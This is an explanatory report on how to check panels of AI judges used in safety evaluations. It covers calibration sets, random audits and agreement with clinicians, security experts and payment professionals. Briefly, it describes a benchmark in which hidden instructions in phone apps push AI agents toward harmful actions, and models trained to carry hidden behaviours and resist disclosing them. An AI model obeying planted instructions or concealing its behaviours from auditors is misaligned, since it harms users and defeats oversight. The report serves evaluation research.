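An evaluator may want some assurance about the verdicts that nobody reviews. According to Kohli and to Zhou and Lin, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee about how often the judge agrees with humans. Its method uses a single model's confidence, instead of a panel's votes, to decide which cases to escalate.

Guarantees of this kind usually depend on a calibration set, a sample of cases with human labels. The evaluator uses it to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people often enough, and escalates every case below it. If the judge's confidence is above the threshold in 200 of the labelled cases and it agrees with people on 190 of them, the observed agreement is 95%. Allowing for chance, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%.

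This assurance applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, not to any single verdict, and only as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. If the people who labelled the cases are wrong, a verdict that agrees with them is wrong too. If unsafe cases are rare, a judge can meet the target while missing all of them, so a safety team would need a separate limit on misses.

An evaluator could use the share of judges who agree, instead of one model's confidence, to decide which verdicts to accept and which to escalate. The accuracy of the accepted verdicts could then be no higher than the panel's accuracy on unanimous cases, which was 90.9% for the nine-judge panel on MNLI. An evaluator who required 95% accuracy would therefore have had to escalate every case.

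### Why unanimous verdicts need random audits

People who review only split cases miss the errors on which the judges agree. If splits became rarer after developers updated the judge models, the evaluator could not tell whether the judges had become more accurate or just more alike. A critique round can cause the same confusion by removing splits without correcting errors.

Evaluators can avoid this by picking some unanimous cases at random and having people label them without seeing the panel's verdict. An audit of 32 of the 319 unanimous MNLI items would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 29 errors. If only 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, the evaluator has to check about 300 for the same chance of finding one.

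The largest share of audits should go to unanimous "safe" verdicts, because that is the verdict when every judge misses a harm. Sampling each type of harm and each language separately also makes sense, because a low overall error rate can hide a small group of cases in which the judges are often wrong together.

An audit may reveal a pattern in the panel's errors that reviewers can act on. The panel answered "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. A reviewer who noticed this could have checked every unanimous "contradiction" instead of a random sample.

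Audits have to continue for as long as the panel is in use. Zhou and Lin simulated a change in the cases by gradually replacing self-contradictory claims, on which their panel made few shared errors, with claims containing altered numbers. The share of false claims that the panel accepted rose from about 1% to 42.9%. A fresh test on 190 labelled claims detected the problem in nine out of ten trials when only a tenth of the false claims were of the new kind. When the new claims contained altered names instead of numbers, the same test detected the problem in only three out of ten.

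## Whether panel verdicts match human experts and known outcomes

Audits show how often a panel is wrong about single cases. A risk assessment usually reports a broader figure, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are unsafe, and errors in single cases can distort it considerably:

measured unsafe rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a panel misses 20% of unsafe replies and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, the panel flags 13.5% of replies. If the developer then cuts the true rate to 1%, the panel flags 10.7%, a drop of about one fifth when the true rate fell by four fifths. With other error rates, misses and false alarms can cancel out, so the overall rate is right even though many verdicts are wrong. To detect either problem, an evaluator has to compare the panel's verdicts with an outside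 standard.

### Four judges and two clinicians

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the shortened messages. Replies counted as acceptable if they acknowledged that information was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as overconfident if they gave a definite answer as if nothing were missing.

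The same four models judged all 200 replies independently, without a critique round. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or the names of the models. The stricter clinician accepted 26 of the 50 and the other accepted 35. In the table, a miss is an overconfident reply that the judge or panel accepted.

| Who decides | Replies accepted | Misses and false alarms by the stricter clinician's labels | Misses and false alarms by the other clinician's labels |
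|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 42 | 17 and 1 | 9 and 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 40 | 16 and 2 | 8 and 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 36 | 12 and 2 | 8 and 7 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 33 | 9 and 2 | 5 and 7 |
| Panel, at least two votes to accept | 41 | 16 and 1 | 9 and 3 |
| Panel, at least three votes to accept | 35 | 12 and 3 | 7 and 7 |
| Panel, all four votes to accept | 31 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 9 |

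All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician.

The panel split two to two on six replies. The stricter clinician rejected four of them and the other clinician rejected two. Counting ties as acceptable therefore adds four misses and avoids two false alarms by the stricter clinician's standard, and adds two misses and avoids four false alarms by the other's.

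The panel that needed three votes accepted 35 of the 50 replies, as many as the more lenient clinician. Comparing only their acceptance rates would have suggested perfect agreement, but they disagreed on 14 replies.

Pooling the judges' votes did little to improve agreement with the clinicians. The rule that accepts ties reached a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician, while the four judges averaged about 0.38 individually. Requiring all four votes, which lets any judge flag a reply, raised kappa to 0.56, but Grok alone reached 0.55. None of the panel rules agreed with the other clinician more than the average single judge did.

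The panel did help with ranking the models. GPT-5.5 rated only 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges gave that rating to 30% of them on average. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when the full panel judged. The panel's ranking stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one judge.

Afrasyab calls the comparison of decision rules exploratory. The kappa of 0.56 has a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.79, and the kappa of 0.30 has a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.48. The conversations were the first 50 in a dataset, not a random sample, and the 50 labelled replies came from only 33 different messages. The yes-or-no criterion also doesn't account for the quality of any interim advice, so it can classify a prudent reply as overconfident.

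The automatic cuts also left 24 of the 33 messages ending in the middle of a word, and seven messages concerned administrative or rewriting tasks, for which uncertainty is the wrong test. These flaws probably don't explain the judges' leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical messages that Afrasyab considered truly incomplete, the gap between the panel's average and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points. That majority largely reflects the stricter view, because Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies.

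Model judges can also be too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer 300 clinical questions each, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to list missing evidence and not to commit to an answer without enough evidence. GPT-5.4 nano labelled 49.3% of the ordinary answers unsafe and 24.7% of the answers given under the added instructions, an improvement of 24.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found an improvement of only 13.1 points.

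Physicians reviewed a sample of answers that nano had flagged and Sonnet had passed, and considered all 46 assessable answers safe. In another sample, nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. A developer who relied on nano would have reported almost twice the safety gain measured with Sonnet.

### Three judges and one security expert

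The panel in *SecRespond* came much closer to its human standard. The researchers broke into ten of their own cloud computers and asked AI agents to investigate a copy of each disk, report what had happened and plan the repairs. Security experts used the details of these staged attacks to write 280 checkpoints for what the agents should find, such as a scheduled task that lets an intruder's program survive a restart. For each checkpoint, a judge awards up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for the repair plan.

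A security expert graded ten runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The three judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.94. The average difference was 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

The researchers did not compare any single judge with the expert, so this does not show that the task needed three judges. Over all the checkpoints, the judges' correlations with one another were 0.86 to 0.87. If they were the same for the 60 checkpoints that the expert graded, a typical single judge's correlation with the expert would have been roughly 0.96 × √((1 + 2 × 0.865) / 3), or 0.92.

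The difference from the medical study is probably largely because *SecRespond*'s criteria are easier to check. Its judges decide whether the agent's report covers a given checkpoint, while judges in the medical study have to work out what a shortened message leaves out and how much caution that requires. Agreement with humans can vary by criterion even when the judges and conversations stay the same. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests chatbots on users with delusions, three judges each agreed well with human annotators on safety (alphas of 0.74 to 0.86) but much less on empathy (0.17 to 0.57).

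The number of experts also affects how good a panel looks. The medical study would have found three of its four judges about right if it had used only the more lenient clinician, and all four too lenient if it had used only the stricter one. *SecRespond* had one expert, so nobody knows how much a second would have disagreed. Two experts would probably disagree less about whether a report mentions a scheduled task than about how cautious medical advice should be.

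The tasks also differ. The judges in *SecRespond* used the same checklist as the expert to measure how well agents did a defined job. If the checklist omitted a serious problem, the judges and the expert could all have missed it and still agreed. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that models can apply a detailed rubric, but not that they can find a danger nobody has listed.

### When a checklist is not enough

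Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, also used a checklist, with much worse results. Dussert's system, GOVLLM, checks chatbot replies against European rules on AI, privacy and security. The test had 49 cases under five criteria, with four yes-or-no questions per case. One question is whether the reply acknowledges its limitations where they matter to the user's decision. The expected answers are based on violation patterns that Dussert took from regulators' decisions and published guidelines, but experts have not yet validated the answers.

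The judges were four small models that ran on a laptop. Dussert tested them with the questions in their original order, in reverse and in a mixed order:

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Mistral was unaffected by question order but barely beat the 50% expected by chance. Phi-4-mini seemed robust when Dussert reversed the questions, but its agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% in the mixed order. An evaluator who tried only one alternative order could have missed this drop. Each criterion had about ten cases, so the size of such changes is very uncertain.

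Across the three orders, the best judge matched 69.1% of the expected answers and the ordinary panel matched 61.8%. The panel's figure is almost the same as the average of the judges' own rates (61.7%), which suggests that Dussert averaged the rates instead of counting votes. If so, the panel could not have beaten its best member. A specialised panel, which assigned each criterion to the judge that had done best on it, reached 72.6%. But Dussert chose the specialists and tested them on the same cases, so the 3.5-point gain over the best judge may not carry over to new cases.

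GOVLLM's questions require more interpretation than *SecRespond*'s checkpoints, and GOVLLM's judges are far weaker models. Either difference could explain the low agreement. Running strong judges on GOVLLM's 49 cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Twenty-six professionals and five risk assessments

A panel's scores can also be too high even when it ranks systems sensibly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, asked five models to describe five levels of payment risk and name three types of merchant for each level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, put grocery stores at the lowest level and casinos at the highest. Each model then scored all five texts ten times, and 26 professionals from a payment network scored them by the same criteria on a ten-point scale.

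The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the professionals' on average, and higher for 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text, so averaging the judges would not remove the difference. Concealing who had written the texts reduced the difference only to 0.43.

The panel's consensus would have been a misleading standard for judging how models score their own text. GPT-5.1 scored its own text 0.33 points below the other judges' average, which made its self-scoring look too harsh, but only 0.01 points below the professionals' average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own text 1.14 points above the professionals' average.

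Wang and colleagues also compared the models' risk levels with the risk in four years of data on fraud, disputed payments and refunds, and found rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.77. This tests the models' risk assessments, not the judges' scores of them. Ranking the five models by the professionals' judgments and by the data gave the same best and worst models, but GPT-5.1 came second with the professionals and fourth by the data. With so few merchant types per model, the order in the middle could easily be due to chance.

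*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found a larger gap in scores. Its main judge ranked transcripts in roughly the same order as three experts in chemical and biological safety, with correlations of 0.78 for an AI's defences and 0.63 for harmful responses. But the judge's scores were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points for defences and 18.4 points for harmful responses. The judge was therefore too lenient on defences, especially in the transcripts that the experts considered most unsafe. Such scores may still rank systems correctly, but a system could reach a required minimum score and fail by the experts' standard.

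### What can serve as the standard

Saying that a judge "agrees with humans" means little without specifying which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error does not explain the difference.

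Experts can disagree for good reasons. Afrasyab suggests that one clinician may want a chatbot to ask for missing facts first, while another accepts conditional advice that admits the uncertainty. A majority label hides this disagreement, so an evaluator should report the panel's agreement with each expert separately. The medical study did this, as did *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), in which one expert accepted 74% of a judge's assessments and another accepted 71%. The two experts agreed closely on whether the scores were right (kappa of 0.79) but hardly at all on the quality of the explanations (0.12).

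Expert ratings can be a weaker standard depending on how they are produced. The maritime experts read the judge's assessment before deciding whether to accept it, which may have influenced them. In *PatientAgentBench*, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations without seeing the panel's scores, but they had first done three practice rounds, after which the researchers analysed their disagreements with the panel. This may have taught the clinicians to score more like the panel. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of 90 answers. The physician had labelled 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of them.

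Some harms leave a record that a program can check. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests whether hidden instructions in phone apps can lead an AI agent to take harmful actions. A program inspects the phone's final state, and a judge decides only the runs that remain unclear. For two of the agents, a human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. But automatic checks also make mistakes. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) warns that they can label a repetitive loop as verification or a server failure as a model failure.

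Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and check whether an assessment finds it, which provides a known answer for a whole system before any harm occurs. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained models further to resist disclosing it. But all 56 models have a flaw, so measuring false alarms would require adding models without one. A panel that finds planted flaws may also still miss flaws that arise in ordinary training.

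The most direct way to check a forecast of harm is to compare it with later incidents, but these take time to appear and records of them are often incomplete. A lack of reported incidents may mean that a system is safe, that few people have used it or that nobody has noticed the damage. If developers withdraw every system that a panel rates as dangerous, they also never learn which of those ratings were false alarms.

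Experts and programs have mostly checked parts of an assessment, such as single replies, checkpoints and runs, which evaluators then combine into a score for a system. *AuditBench* covers whole systems, but it tests an investigator agent rather than a panel of judges. SaferAI has not yet compared its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks with real incidents. The medical study, *SecRespond* and GOVLLM did not test a panel's overall verdict on a system, such as "safe to release", against experts, planted flaws or later incidents.

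Testing a panel's overall verdicts would require many systems. If a panel judged ten systems and got all ten right, it could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong about as many as roughly a quarter of similar systems. Adding thousands of transcripts from the same ten systems would not fix this, because there would still be only ten overall verdicts to check.

### What a panel-based assessment should publish

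The problems in these studies suggest a minimum that lets an outsider check a panel's result:

- *The standard.* The report should state who the experts were, how the evaluator chose the cases and whether the experts had seen the panel's verdicts. It should give results for each expert separately. For automatic checks, it should also preserve the underlying record.
- *Each judge's vote on every case, before and after critique.* Without the first votes, nobody can tell whether the critique corrected errors or only removed disagreement.
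- *The decision rule, including how it treats ties.* In the medical study, the same votes yield an acceptance rate of 62%, 70% or 82%, depending on whether a reply needs four, three or two votes. The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing the results.
- *Misses and false alarms, as counts.* A single agreement figure can hide a dangerous number of misses, and a percentage can hide how few cases it describes. GPT-5.4 nano's perfect record on unsafe answers, for instance, consists of six answers.
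- *The result of the best single judge on the same cases.* The evaluator should choose that judge on other cases, or the comparison will favour it. In *PatientAgentBench*, the researchers found that adding weaker judges reduced agreement with clinicians, and they kept only two.

The medical study comes close to this minimum. Afrasyab released every judge's votes and every rater's labels, and compared several decision rules with single judges, but chose the best judge using the same 50 replies. Some evaluators can't publish their transcripts, which contain patient data or instructions for a weapon, but they can still publish the votes and the experts' labels under case numbers. That is enough to recalculate the misses, the false alarms and the effect of a different decision rule.
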